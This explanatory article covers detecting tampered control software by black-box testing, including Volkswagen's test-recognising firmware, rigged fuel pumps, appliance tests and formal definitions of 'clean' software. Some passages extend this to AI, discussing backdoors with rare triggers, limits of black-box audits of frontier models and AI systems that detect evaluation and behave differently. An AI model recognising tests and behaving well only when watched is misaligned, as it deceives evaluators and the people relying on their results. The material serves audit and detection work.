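# Detecting tampered AI or control software in regulated products by black-box testing

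## Background: approval tests, tampering and what a black-box tester can see

Black-box testing for tampered software checks whether a product behaves in use as it did in its approval test. The tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs, not its code or internal state. For a diesel car, the inputs include the speed and throttle position, and the output of interest is the amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the exhaust. For a program that scores loan applicants, the input is an application and the output is a score. Computer scientists began studying the subject seriously after 2015, when US regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust properly in the laboratory but poorly on the road.

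Those cars had passed their official tests. To see how that could happen, it helps to know what an official test establishes.

### How a product gets approved

A carmaker needs official permission, called type approval, before it can sell a new model. An authority grants this approval for the whole model after tests on a sample. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the maker applies to a single authority in one member state and submits a folder of technical data. Testing laboratories known as technical services then run the required tests on vehicles that the maker supplies and that must be representative of the type. If everything is in order, the authority certifies the type. The maker itself then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, declaring that it matches the approved type. Britain's Vehicle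 Certification Agency explains in *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)* that approval works this way because testing every vehicle is not practical.

American approval works on the same principle but divides the work differently. A certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers a "test group" of cars with similar design and emission characteristics, according to the agency's *Overview of Certification and Compliance for Vehicles and Engines*. Manufacturers run the pre-production tests themselves or hire independent laboratories, according to TransportPolicy.net's guide to US compliance and enforcement. EPA also runs confirmatory tests, and its programme continues after approval with tests of vehicles fresh off the assembly line and privately owned vehicles already in use.

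In an emissions test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the body stays still, and follows a prescribed speed profile. This fixed sequence of conditions is called the test cycle. When the diesel scandal broke, the European Union had only one, the New European Driving Cycle, which many countries have since replaced with a newer worldwide cycle. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, regard the single cycle as a major weakness, because writing software that recognises the test is trivial once engineers know precisely what it looks like.

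Approval therefore relies on two inferences, that every unit the maker builds will perform like the sample and that it will perform on every journey as it would in the test cycle. Neither inference is very secure. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, an account from the emission-control industry, describes certification as testing prototypes, sometimes almost hand-made, that are very carefully maintained and operated by well-trained drivers.

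European law provides a stronger check on whether production cars match the approved design than on whether they behave on the road as they do in the test. The authority must take samples from production and repeat approval checks or tests on them, at least once every three years where no other rule sets the frequency. This would catch a factory that drifts from the approved design, but not a design that was always meant to behave differently on the road, because the check repeats the official test. Where a test procedure allows a range of values, the authority must choose at random within the range, which makes the test slightly less predictable but still keeps the car under official test conditions. EPA made a larger change in 1999 when, according to MECA, it reduced its requirements before sale and expanded testing of vehicles in use.

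### Who gets to look inside

Most people with a reason to look for tampering cannot use white-box analysis, which means examining a system's code, parameters or internal state, for example to find the line that checks for a test. A car's owner does not own its software, and the maker's intellectual property rights restrict reverse engineering. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) conclude in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that observing the finished product is the only way to detect this kind of tampering without breaching those rights.

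Machine-learned components add a difficulty that no licence can remove. An engineer can read the rules in a conventional controller, but a neural network contains a great many numbers set by training, and having all of them is not enough to explain what the network will do.

The conclusion about observation is too strong for the authorities themselves, though, because European approval authorities and their technical services have a right to any vehicle software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. Access is more restricted for AI. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, whose text activeMind.legal reprints, a market surveillance authority gets the source code of a high-risk AI system only on a reasoned request. The code must be necessary for assessing conformity, and the authority must first have exhausted testing and documentation, or found them insufficient. Black-box testing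 is therefore part of what an authority has to try before it can ask for the source code.

The access that outside evaluators get to the most advanced AI models depends mostly on the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators can often only query the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written-out reasoning. They also have little time. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers limit access because an evaluator who sees more could leak trade secrets or learn how to get round the model's safeguards, and because supervising deeper access takes up staff. "Grey-box" access is an intermediate level that gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model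 assigns to its possible next words. Outsiders have no better access after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the regulator who arrives after the fact as the typical black-box investigator.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that limiting auditors to black-box access greatly weakens an audit, since an auditor with access to the internals can mount stronger attacks on the model and interpret it more thoroughly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box access, which lets an auditor examine the same system that people will use, whatever its internal design, and exposes few secrets. Similarly, an emission controller sets how much cleaning fluid to inject, but only a measurement at the tailpipe shows how much NOx comes out.

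In making that case, the paper treats the results of a black-box audit as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. They do match if the system handles the auditor's queries like anybody else's, but the guarantee fails if the system can tell the two apart, as Volkswagen's cars could.

### Where the tampering happens

A maker can build the switch into the product before approval. The laboratory sample and the cars on sale then carry identical software, and every unit would pass the official test again. Comparing units would not reveal the switch, so the tester has to test the same unit under different conditions.

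A maker can also submit a unit that differs from the ones it sells. In January 2024 Toyota announced the findings of an investigation into its supplier Toyota Industries. For the horsepower tests of three diesel engines, the supplier had fitted engine control units, the small computers that run an engine, with software that differed from the mass-production version and made the readings smoother. Ten vehicle models worldwide used the engines, and Toyota suspended shipments of them, as Fortune (2024) reported. Japan let the engines keep their certification, according to CarExpert. Because people changed the software by hand, the engines needed no hidden switch. This kind of tampering is also simpler to check for in principle, since a tester can buy a unit from a dealer, run the official test on it and compare the result with the one on file. However, the difference might not stand out from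 ordinary variation between engines, particularly when the special software only smoothed a curve.

The software can also change after approval. Some owners use "chip-tuning", the reprogramming of a vehicle's control units, to get more power or lower fuel consumption, which sometimes raises emissions. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) describes riders of scooters and electric bicycles overriding the built-in speed limit. The manufacturer can also change the software by sending out an update. European rules require manufacturers to report any change in the particulars on file, and the authority then decides whether new tests are needed, so an update that alters those particulars without being reported avoids this review. If the software runs on somebody else's servers, as many AI models do, the user has little or no control over what runs there. To detect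 a change made after approval, the tester needs an unaltered unit or a record of the product's earlier behaviour for comparison.

### Doping and bugs

Computer scientists call tampering by the manufacturer "software doping". *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) informally defines a system as doped if its manufacturer has included hidden functionality that intentionally favours some party against the interest of society or of the software's licensee. The most common example is a printer that refuses a third-party ink cartridge that would work, or reports low toner earlier than it needs to. Some laptops will not charge from another company's charger. Some phones ran faster when their software detected a benchmark, the standard program that reviewers use to compare speeds, and dropped to a lower clock speed the rest of the time. The phones are the closest to the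 diesel cars, because in both cases the software behaves differently during a test.

Chip-tuning fits the definition poorly. Barthe and colleagues list it as a kind of doping, but the owner commissions it and benefits from it, and the manufacturer may have no part in it. Who is responsible matters a good deal for assigning blame but hardly matters for testing, since the exhaust is equally dirty either way.

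Doping is intentional, unlike a bug, which is a mistake that the maker would like to remove. With doping, the maker and the other party disagree about what the software should do, and the software does what the maker wants. The 2019 paper on doping tests adds two differences. Bugs tend to be small coding errors, while doping can involve a considerable part of the program. Makers can also find their own bugs during production, whereas someone else has to uncover doping, using only the finished product. The difference in size is at most a tendency, since a single extra condition can be enough for doping.

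A black-box tester cannot observe intention, because it does not show in inputs and outputs. After one update from Apple, iPhone 6 handsets stopped working if someone outside the authorised network had repaired them. It looked like a punishment for going elsewhere, but the cause turned out to be a glitch, which Apple fixed. The same behaviour could well have counted as doping if there had been a motive behind it. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore leave intention out of their formal definitions and use behaviour alone. Black-box tests can show that emissions jump when a car leaves the test cycle, but someone else has to show why, using documents or witnesses.

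### Test recognition and rare triggers

The tampered software considered here has a trigger, a condition that makes it switch from one behaviour to another. How often ordinary use meets that condition matters greatly to the tester.

Take a toy emission controller, adapted from one that D'Argenio and colleagues use. It reads the throttle, a number above 0 and up to 2, and chooses a dose of urea solution to inject into the exhaust. More solution means less NOx. The official test only uses throttle values up to 1. An honest controller sets the dose to the square of the throttle at all times, and the last line of the program, which stands in for the physics of the engine, then gives NOx equal to half the throttle value. Here is a dishonest one:

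```
read throttle
if throttle ≤ 1:  dose = throttle²
else:             dose = throttle
NOx = throttle³ / (2 × dose)
```

Up to a throttle of 1, no one can distinguish the tampered controller from the honest one. At full throttle, it uses half as much fluid as the honest controller and emits 2 units of NOx instead of 1. This is an example of test recognition, in which software behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. Real switches work the same way but use subtler signs than the throttle.

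Now change the condition:

```
read throttle
if throttle = 1.25:  dose = throttle² / 100
else:                dose = throttle²
NOx = throttle³ / (2 × dose)
```

This controller behaves correctly on the test cycle and on almost every road. But when the throttle reads exactly 1.25, it emits 62.5 units of NOx, a hundred times the proper amount. That reading is a rare trigger, a condition seldom met in tests or in use that makes otherwise sound software misbehave.

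Suppose the sensor reports the throttle in steps of 0.0001, giving 20,000 possible readings. The first controller emits too much on 10,000 of them and the second on one. A tester who tries a single reading at random has a 1 in 2 chance of picking one where the first controller emits too much, although just above 1 the excess is too small to measure. The chance of hitting the second controller's trigger is 1 in 20,000. A real controller responds to sequences of speeds, temperatures and pressures, and a language model to any text that someone can type, so both have far more than 20,000 possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues also see the limits of sampling as an obstacle to high-confidence results from black-box access to AI models.

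The two patterns also suit different motives. A maker who wants to save fluid or sell a livelier car gains only while the cheat is running, so it has to run most of the time, and a tester who measures ordinary driving instead of the official cycle will soon detect it. A saboteur, or someone who plants a backdoor (a hidden function activated by a secret input), may need the misbehaviour only once, at a moment they choose. A month of clean measurements on ordinary roads would therefore be strong evidence against commercial cheating, but very weak evidence against sabotage or a backdoor.

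Some programs fall between these two. A controller that cuts the dose only below freezing would look like the first program in Norway and the second in Sicily. How much a tester can conclude from a clean result therefore depends on both the number of tests and how much of the product's ordinary use they covered.

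## How software recognises test conditions

A defeat device is, roughly, a design element that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the official test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) divides such a device into a discriminator that detects the test, a swap that changes the engine's settings, and the resulting gap between laboratory and road emissions. It also argues that some AI systems have the same structure. A black-box tester can measure only the gap, but the gap is much easier to find if the tester knows what discriminators tend to respond to. The best evidence on that comes from people who read the code.

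### Reading the firmware

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyses the software in the Bosch EDC17, an engine control unit found in many diesel cars, including all those in the Volkswagen scandal. Bosch builds the unit and writes its software, and each carmaker sets the numerical constants to suit a particular model. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers had written any of the code. For documentation they used Bosch's function sheets, which are block diagrams of what each part of the software does. Car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading these sheets online. The researchers could not be certain that the sheets were authentic, but they checked that key parts matched the code.

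Researchers worked out by hand how Volkswagen's defeat device operated, building on earlier work by Felix Domke and Daniel Lange on a Volkswagen Sharan. They then wrote a program called CurveDiff to search for the same device in other firmware images (copies of the software installed on a control unit). CurveDiff looks for code that evaluates two curves at the time elapsed since the engine started and checks whether the distance driven lies between the two values. It then compares those curves with the official test cycles.

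The team ran CurveDiff on 963 images. It completed the analysis of 924 and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44 per cent. The researchers used whatever images they could get from tuning sites and Volkswagen's repair portal, so this figure is not an estimate of how common cheating was among cars. In 73 of the 406, the check was in the code, but its constants were set so that no drive could match it. The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average, which the researchers said was more than a hundred times faster than testing the car in a laboratory.

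### Comparing a drive with the test

The devices that Contag and colleagues found all treat a drive as a test until some reading rules that out. This makes sense for a cheat, because the maker loses very little if the car runs cleanly for a while on an ordinary drive, but could lose the approval if the software misses a real test.

General Motors used a crude form of test recognition in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off, so the software treated the air conditioning being on as a sign that no test was under way. It then enriched the fuel mixture to cure a stalling problem, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

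Volkswagen's version is far more elaborate. Its software stores the result in a variable labelled "acoustic condition" in the function sheets, with 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. In one firmware image, the variable can become 1 only if four readings are in range when the engine starts. The coolant, fuel and oil must each be between −50 and 140 °C, which is almost always true, and the air pressure must be at least 795 hectopascals. That is roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres, so a car started above that altitude would normally not enter test mode.

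Several events can then cancel test mode during the drive, such as a set time passing after the driver first presses the accelerator beyond a certain point, or the engine completing a set number of revolutions. From May 2007 the software also compared the distance driven with the official test cycles. For each cycle, it stores an upper and a lower curve that give the range of distances a car following the cycle could have covered by each moment. If the car leaves this range, the software rules out that cycle, even if the car later returns to the range. Once the software has ruled out every cycle, it switches to road mode.

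The American city cycle, FTP-75, covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. A car on a motorway at a steady 100 km/h covers the same distance in 640 seconds, so it would leave the band for that cycle within minutes.

The comparison uses total distance, however, and ignores the speed at any given moment. Suppose a tester follows the official profile but alternates between driving 10 km/h too fast for 30 seconds and 10 km/h too slowly for the next 30. The car is never more than about 83 metres ahead of where it should be. This drive looks quite different from the official cycle on a speed chart, yet it could easily stay within the band, and the car's emissions would stay low. To expose this kind of trigger, a tester has to let the difference in distance build up.

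Volkswagen kept refining the check. The earliest versions with distance curves had five pairs, later ones had seven, and some images from December 2014 had ten. One of those ten bands was loose enough to match ten known test cycles. A loose band matches more tests but also more ordinary drives, during which the car would then run cleanly. To limit such false matches, three of the ten profiles also checked the steering wheel. If the driver turned it more than 20° from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. The researchers found the steering check in four images, all for the Passat. Californian regulators were already investigating Volkswagen's emissions when those images appeared.

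### What the switch changes

The acoustic condition selects between two sets of values at many points in the engine software. One of these points controls fuel injection. In test mode, the software corrects the amount of fuel by a fixed constant, and on the road by an amount that depends on engine speed.

The software also controls how much exhaust gas the engine draws back into its intake. Recirculating more exhaust greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Cutting recirculation on the road would make the filter last longer but raise NOx emissions. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Contag and colleagues confirmed in 247 firmware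 images that the acoustic condition affected the recirculation settings.

A function sheet from June 2005 shows the switch affecting two subsystems, both related to fuel injection. By 2009 it affected ten.

*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), a first-hand account of taking apart the code of an EDC17 control unit, explains that the software always calculates everything and then selects which results to use. This helps it meet strict deadlines even in the worst case. The clean and dirty modes should therefore take the same computing time, so a tester would probably learn nothing from timing the unit and has to measure the exhaust instead.

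### Timers, temperatures and gradual weakening

A defeat device can work without any comparison with the test cycle. In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler said its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A week later a German environmental group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, accused the company of exceeding emissions limits with the Fiat 500X. Contag and colleagues examined that car's firmware and found a timer, but no acoustic condition or distance curves.

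The 500X has a catalyst that traps NOx for between 30 and 300 seconds before it needs purging. During a purge, the engine uses extra fuel for a few seconds, which puts more load on the particulate filter. The software has two sets of rules for when to purge, labelled "homologation" (type approval) and "real driving" in the function sheet. The homologation rules can start a purge only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, and only until the car has burned 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit is reached, only the real-driving rules apply, and the catalyst purges less often.

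The European test cycle lasts just under 20 minutes, so the car would finish it with nearly seven minutes to spare. Fiat Chrysler's statement might have been literally true, since a timer doesn't detect whether a car is in a laboratory. But the labels are hard to explain innocently. The researchers also note that their main findings agree with tests by Germany's vehicle authority.

Software can also use temperature to recognise a test, because official tests standardise the temperature of the laboratory. Volkswagen's limits of −50 and 140 °C were too wide to have any practical effect, but they were constants that the carmaker could set. If the lower limit for coolant had been 20 °C, the same line of code would have turned test mode off for every cold start on a winter morning. Carmakers sometimes defend such ranges as necessary to protect the engine, and courts have had to decide when this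 defence is valid.

In a black-box test, software that responds to running time can look the same as software that responds to engine temperature. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) describes a test in which the European driving cycle was driven twice in a row. Many emission-cleaning techniques need a hot engine and none needs a cold one, so the second run should have produced less NOx. Instead, the cleaning worked less well after the first run. The paper concludes that the system may be responding to engine temperature or running time. A tester could try to separate the two by switching the engine off after the first run and restarting it while it is still hot. A drop in emissions would then suggest a timer that starts with the engine, while continued high emissions would suggest a response to temperature.

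A controller can also weaken its emission controls gradually. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the EU's definition of a defeat device, which covers "activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" any part of the emission control system. "Modulating" would include gradual weakening.

The first dishonest toy controller from the previous section behaves this way. Its code contains a sharp condition, a throttle above 1, but its emissions do not jump there:

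| Throttle | NOx, honest controller | NOx, dishonest controller | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

A tester who allows for 20 per cent ordinary variation would see nothing wrong until the throttle passed 1.2. Comparing neighbouring readings would not help either, because each is only slightly worse than the last. The tester needs to compare readings that are far apart and know roughly how an untampered controller would behave between them.

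### Results that go the wrong way

An increase in emissions alone does not show tampering, since a car that works harder usually pollutes more. Results are hardest to explain innocently when they are the opposite of what physics would suggest, as with the hot engine that cleaned its exhaust less well. For their 2019 paper, Biewer and colleagues drove a version of the European cycle with extra speeding up and slowing down, always within 14 km/h of the official speed. NOx rose to 3.24 times its level on the standard cycle, an increase of 404 mg/km, while carbon dioxide fell slightly. Carbon dioxide roughly tracks the fuel burned, so the engine was probably not working harder overall, although bursts of acceleration can raise NOx by themselves.

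Household appliances produced an even clearer example. After the diesel scandal, the EU funded a project called ANTICSS to find out whether makers were manipulating energy-efficiency tests in the same way. Oeko-Institut's *ANTICSS Final Report* (2021) describes a washing machine with a capacity of 10 kg. The official test uses full and half loads, so the project tried others:

| Load (kg) | Energy used (kWh) | In the official test? |
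|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | no |
| 4 | 0.63 | no |
| 5 | 0.55 | yes |
| 6 | 0.95 | no |
| 6.5 | 0.92 | no |
| 8 | 0.88 | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | yes |

One extra kilogram of laundry raised energy consumption by 73 per cent, and a 6 kg wash used more energy than a full drum. The project's tests could not establish whether the machine recognised the exact test loads or ran efficiently at loads near them, which would also benefit some households. A few washes at 4.8 and 5.2 kg might have distinguished between these explanations.

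### Fuel pumps that were accurate at five gallons

In 1995, drivers in Los Angeles and Orange counties began complaining that filling stations owned by Mepco Oil had cheated them. Inspectors visited the stations and ran their standard test, pumping five or ten gallons into a calibrated container. The pumps passed, but the complaints continued.

After months of undercover work, the county accused four men of reprogramming the chips in 140 pumps at 12 stations. When investigators pumped random amounts, the pumps delivered 7 to 25 per cent less than the display showed, deputy district attorney Dana Aratani said in the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps*. County officials quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* added that the pumps were also accurate at one gallon, another amount that inspectors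 routinely tested. Mepco and its president paid $640,000 to settle a civil suit without admitting liability. A station owner and his brother later pleaded guilty to felony conspiracy in 1999, according to Zev Yaroslavsky's *A measure of good news?*

A pump's software has no information about when the customer will stop unless someone enters an amount beforehand. To be accurate at five gallons and short at four, the pump presumably let the display run ahead of the fuel, then delivered extra fuel to catch up as the count approached a standard amount. A pump that was 25 per cent short at a reading of four gallons would have delivered three, and would then have had to deliver two more while the display counted one. Anyone watching the flow closely would have noticed, but inspectors checked only the final total.

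The inspectors can also be the trigger. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported an earlier case in which investigators made five undercover purchases and each time got 8 to 10 per cent less fuel than they paid for. When other investigators arrived in marked county vehicles and identified themselves, the pumps were accurate. Officials declined to say how the station's workers made the adjustment. Varying the amount of fuel might have revealed nothing here, because the shortfall depended on who was buying.

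### Appliances with special instructions

The cheating in the fuel pumps and diesel cars relied on software, but ANTICSS found that a maker can often cheat without it. EU ecodesign rules published since 2019 prohibit products that detect a test and automatically change their performance, but the project considered this prohibition too narrow. ANTICSS defines circumvention as designing a product, or prescribing test instructions, so that the product behaves differently specifically during the test to get better results. This covers automatic detection, settings or alterations made for the test, and products that are efficient only for a short time after someone starts using them.

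The project collected 39 suspicious cases from experts and tested 24 product models in eight categories. It looked for circumvention by changing the suspected test condition and keeping everything else close to the official method. It treated a difference as significant if it exceeded the tolerance that regulators allow when they check a declared value. The project did not establish how repeatable its modified tests were, which is a weakness because its findings depend on comparing those tests with the official ones.

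It classed one model as circumvention and five as "borderline", meaning that consumers could in theory get the same benefit but rarely would. The project had chosen suspicious models, so six out of 24 is a poor estimate of the rate among appliances in general.

The clear case was a dishwasher. Only test laboratories received instructions to remove or move many of its fittings, including a third rack, so that 16 place settings would fit. As sold, the machine held 12 and used 29 per cent more energy and 34 per cent more water per setting than in the official test.

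The borderline cases exploited particular features of the official method. One refrigerator switched off its display once its door had stayed closed for 24 hours. Nobody opens the door in the official test, so the display stayed off throughout. Counting the display's normal use raised the annual consumption figure from 169 to 186 kWh and lowered the energy rating by one class. An oven set to 190 °C held that temperature for about 20 minutes of the energy test and then let it fall to 89 °C. It heated up again once the tester opened the door, just before the separate temperature test. Either the door opening or a timer could have triggered the reheating.

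A suspicious response to a test is not always dishonest. The official test video for televisions cuts between scenes every few seconds, and one model responded by gradually dimming its backlight, which reduced its power use from about 95 to 85 watts. The test laboratory thought that ordinary broadcasts never contained such rapid cuts. However, the manufacturer had declared 110 watts, well above the measured figure, so the dimming had not improved the model's label, and the project did not class it as a case of circumvention.

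ANTICSS did not prove that any model had software designed to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's was. It also varied the surrounding conditions for washing machines and tumble driers to check whether hidden software was responding to them, and found no evidence that it was.

### When the sample is special

The project distinguished circumvention from "golden samples", which are units that a maker specially selects or prepares for the test. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, disclosed that it had modified the inner door linings of cars for side-impact tests, but not those of the cars it sold. The engines that Toyota Industries tested with special software were also golden samples.

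A tester cannot learn about the door linings in the cars on sale by crashing the car Daihatsu prepared, whatever the speed or angle. To detect a difference, the tester has to compare the prepared car with one from a dealer.

| Trigger | Documented case | What a tester would vary |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered over time | Volkswagen | Speed, for long enough that the total distance differs from the test cycle |
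| Steering | Volkswagen Passat, 2014 | Steering angle, beyond 20° for more than a second |
| Temperature or air pressure at the start | Volkswagen | Temperature or altitude at which the engine starts |
| Time since the start, or fuel used | Fiat 500X | Length of the drive, beyond 1,600 seconds or 1.3 litres |
| An accessory in use | General Motors' Cadillacs | Air conditioning, on and off |
| Gradual weakening, with no sharp trigger | Toy controller only | One input at a time, well beyond the test range, comparing distant readings |
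| A standard quantity | Mepco's fuel pumps; possibly the washing machine | Amount of fuel or laundry, between and just beside the standard values |
| No sign of normal use | Refrigerator; possibly the oven | How often and when someone opens the door |
| Test material | Television | Video, using ordinary broadcasts |
| The inspector's presence | Fuel pumps, 1993 | Who appears to be buying |
| Instructions for laboratories only | Dishwasher | Set-up, using the product as sold |
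| None: the maker prepared the sample | Daihatsu; Toyota Industries | No input helps; repeat the official test on a unit from a dealer |

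## Defining when a difference in behaviour counts as tampering

Even if nobody has tampered with a product, its test results usually change when the test conditions change, and they can change when the same test is repeated. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* reports four runs of the official European cycle, all from a cold start in the same Nissan NV200. Two of the runs averaged 182 mg of NOx per kilometre, and the other two produced 207 and 229 mg. One possible reason is that an emission cleaning system can go through internal regeneration phases at times that look random from outside.

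A tester therefore needs a rule, preferably fixed before the test, for which runs to compare and how much they may differ. Computer scientists call a product that satisfies such a rule "clean". One run can show that a car exceeds a legal limit, but it takes at least two to show that a car isn't clean, because cleanness is about the relation between runs. Such a property is called a hyperproperty.

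### The printer that rejects cartridges

The simplest definition grew out of printers that refuse another company's ink. Barthe and colleagues reduce such a printer to a program along these lines:

```
if the cartridge is our brand:  print the document
else:                           turn on the warning light
```

They first consider calling a printer clean if it gives the same output for the same document with every compatible cartridge. This definition rules out the program above, but it would also rule out some legitimate printers. Suppose the maker develops a more efficient file format that needs new technology in the cartridge. The printer handles ordinary documents with any compatible cartridge, but the new format only with the new cartridges. This is unfair to nobody, but the printer fails the definition because its output depends on the cartridge.

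D'Argenio and colleagues solve this by comparing outputs only for a set of standard inputs, which here would be documents in ordinary formats. Biewer and colleagues later restated the definition so that the cartridge is part of the input. A program P is clean if:

```
for all standard inputs i and i′:  if i ≈ i′, then P(i) = P(i′)
```

The symbol ≈ means that two inputs are equivalent. For a printer, two inputs are equivalent if they contain the same document, regardless of the compatible cartridge's brand or toner level, as long as there is enough toner to print it. The program above fails because it prints a document with one brand of cartridge but turns on a warning light for the same document with another.

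Every definition of cleanness relies on an agreement, known as a contract, about matters such as which printer cartridges are compatible and which formats are standard. A tester could instead compare the printer with its written specification, but the manufacturer writes that too, and outsiders may never see it.

### Why this definition passes a diesel cheat

For a car, the standard inputs are the conditions of the official test. The dishonest toy controller from the background section cheats only at throttle values above 1, which the test never uses. It therefore counts as clean, because the definition places no requirement on inputs outside the standard set.

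This gap matters little for printers, because the cheating happens on ordinary documents that everyone agrees are standard. It matters more for emissions tests, which are meant to represent a lot of driving that nobody measures.

Declaring all driving to be standard would not expose the dishonest controller, because each throttle value would still be equivalent only to itself, and the controller always gives the same output for the same throttle value. Treating different throttle values as equivalent would be too strict, because every engine that pollutes more when it works harder would fail. The definition needs to allow for inputs that are close without being equivalent, and for outputs that are close without being equal.

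### Robust cleanness

D'Argenio and colleagues call their solution robust cleanness. It adds four things to the standard inputs:

- d_In, a measure of the distance between two inputs, such as the difference in speed;
- d_Out, a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as the difference in NOx;
- κ_i (kappa), the largest input distance at which the tester still compares the outputs;
- κ_o, the largest output distance that the contract then permits.

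For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the rule is:

```
if i is a standard input and d_In(i, i′) ≤ κ_i,
then d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_o
```

The input i′ does not have to be standard, so the rule covers driving just outside the official test. Biewer and colleagues picture the rule as two tubes, one around the standard inputs and one around the standard outputs. Whenever the inputs stay inside their tube, the outputs must stay inside theirs. Their contract for diesel cars allowed differences from the standard run of up to 15 km/h in speed and up to 180 mg/km in NOx.

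A car receives its inputs over time, so a tester compares traces, which are the recorded inputs and outputs of whole runs. The rule then applies at every moment k:

```
if d_In(i up to j, i′ up to j) ≤ κ_i for every moment j ≤ k,
then d_Out(output for i up to k, output for i′ up to k) ≤ κ_o
```

The rule compares runs moment by moment rather than as wholes, because otherwise a difference in inputs near the end of a run could excuse a difference in emissions near the beginning. Once the inputs have differed by more than κ_i, the product has no further obligation under the rule, even if the inputs later come close again. D'Argenio and colleagues included this exemption so that an untampered program can shut itself down when an unusual input would be harmful.

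As an example, take the two toy controllers. Measure distance as the difference between the latest readings, and set κ_i to 0.5 and κ_o to 0.3. The standard run and a test run might look like this:

| Moment | Standard throttle | Test throttle | Standard NOx | Test NOx, honest | Test NOx, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
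| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.62 |

The honest controller satisfies the contract. Its NOx stays within 0.25 of the standard for the first four moments. The difference reaches 0.40 at moment 5, but it does not count because the throttle is by then 0.8 away from its standard value. The dishonest controller breaks the contract at moment 3, when its NOx is 0.345 too high, and its later behaviour cannot undo the violation.

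One clean trace is little evidence that other traces are clean. D'Argenio and colleagues could prove that the honest controller is clean under a similar contract because they had the code. Their method, self-composition, runs two copies of the program one after the other and checks whether any pair of permitted inputs could make the outputs differ too much. A black-box tester can only search for such a pair, and might never find the one that exposes the toy controller with the rare trigger.

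### Products that vary from run to run

The Nissan did not emit the same amount of NOx each time, even on the same cycle. Computer scientists call such a system nondeterministic, and P(i) then stands for the whole set of outputs that could follow from input i. Robust cleanness has to compare two sets, which takes two conditions:

```
lower half:  for every o in P(i) there is an o′ in P(i′)
             with d_Out(o, o′) ≤ κ_o
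upper half:  for every o′ in P(i′) there is an o in P(i)
             with d_Out(o, o′) ≤ κ_o
```

The lower half requires that for anything the product can do on a standard input, it can do something similar on a nearby input. The upper half requires that anything the product does on a nearby input is close to at least one of its possible standard behaviours.

Each half catches a cheat that the other would miss. Suppose a car runs either clean or dirty at random as soon as it leaves the test cycle. It satisfies the lower half, because a clean run is always possible, and only the upper half rules out the dirty runs. A printer that occasionally jams with its own brand of cartridge and always jams with any other brand satisfies the upper half, because a jam can happen with its own brand too. It fails the lower half, because it can never print with the other brands.

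A black-box tester can check only the upper half. As Biewer and colleagues explain, failing to see an output in a finite number of runs does not show that the product cannot produce it. The printer might have jammed a hundred times with a rival cartridge and still print on the next attempt. Anyone accusing its maker would have to argue from probability, which the definition does not include.

Checking the upper half requires a good record of standard behaviour. If a tester had driven the official cycle in the Nissan only once and measured 182 mg/km, a later run at 229 mg/km would have accounted for 47 mg/km of the permitted difference, even though the driving had not changed.

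### A tolerance that grows with the distance

With a single κ_o, a product that departs slightly from the test gets the same allowance as one that departs a lot. D'Argenio and colleagues offer a more flexible version, f-cleanness or func-cleanness, in which a function f sets the permitted output distance:

```
if i is a standard input, then d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))
```

The function f may return infinity, which means that the contract does not limit the output for inputs at that distance. For a single input and output, robust cleanness is the special case in which f equals κ_o up to a distance of κ_i and infinity beyond it. The two can differ over time. If f-cleanness measures distance by the latest readings, the contract applies again when a car that has strayed from the test cycle returns to it, whereas under robust cleanness it would not apply for the rest of the run.

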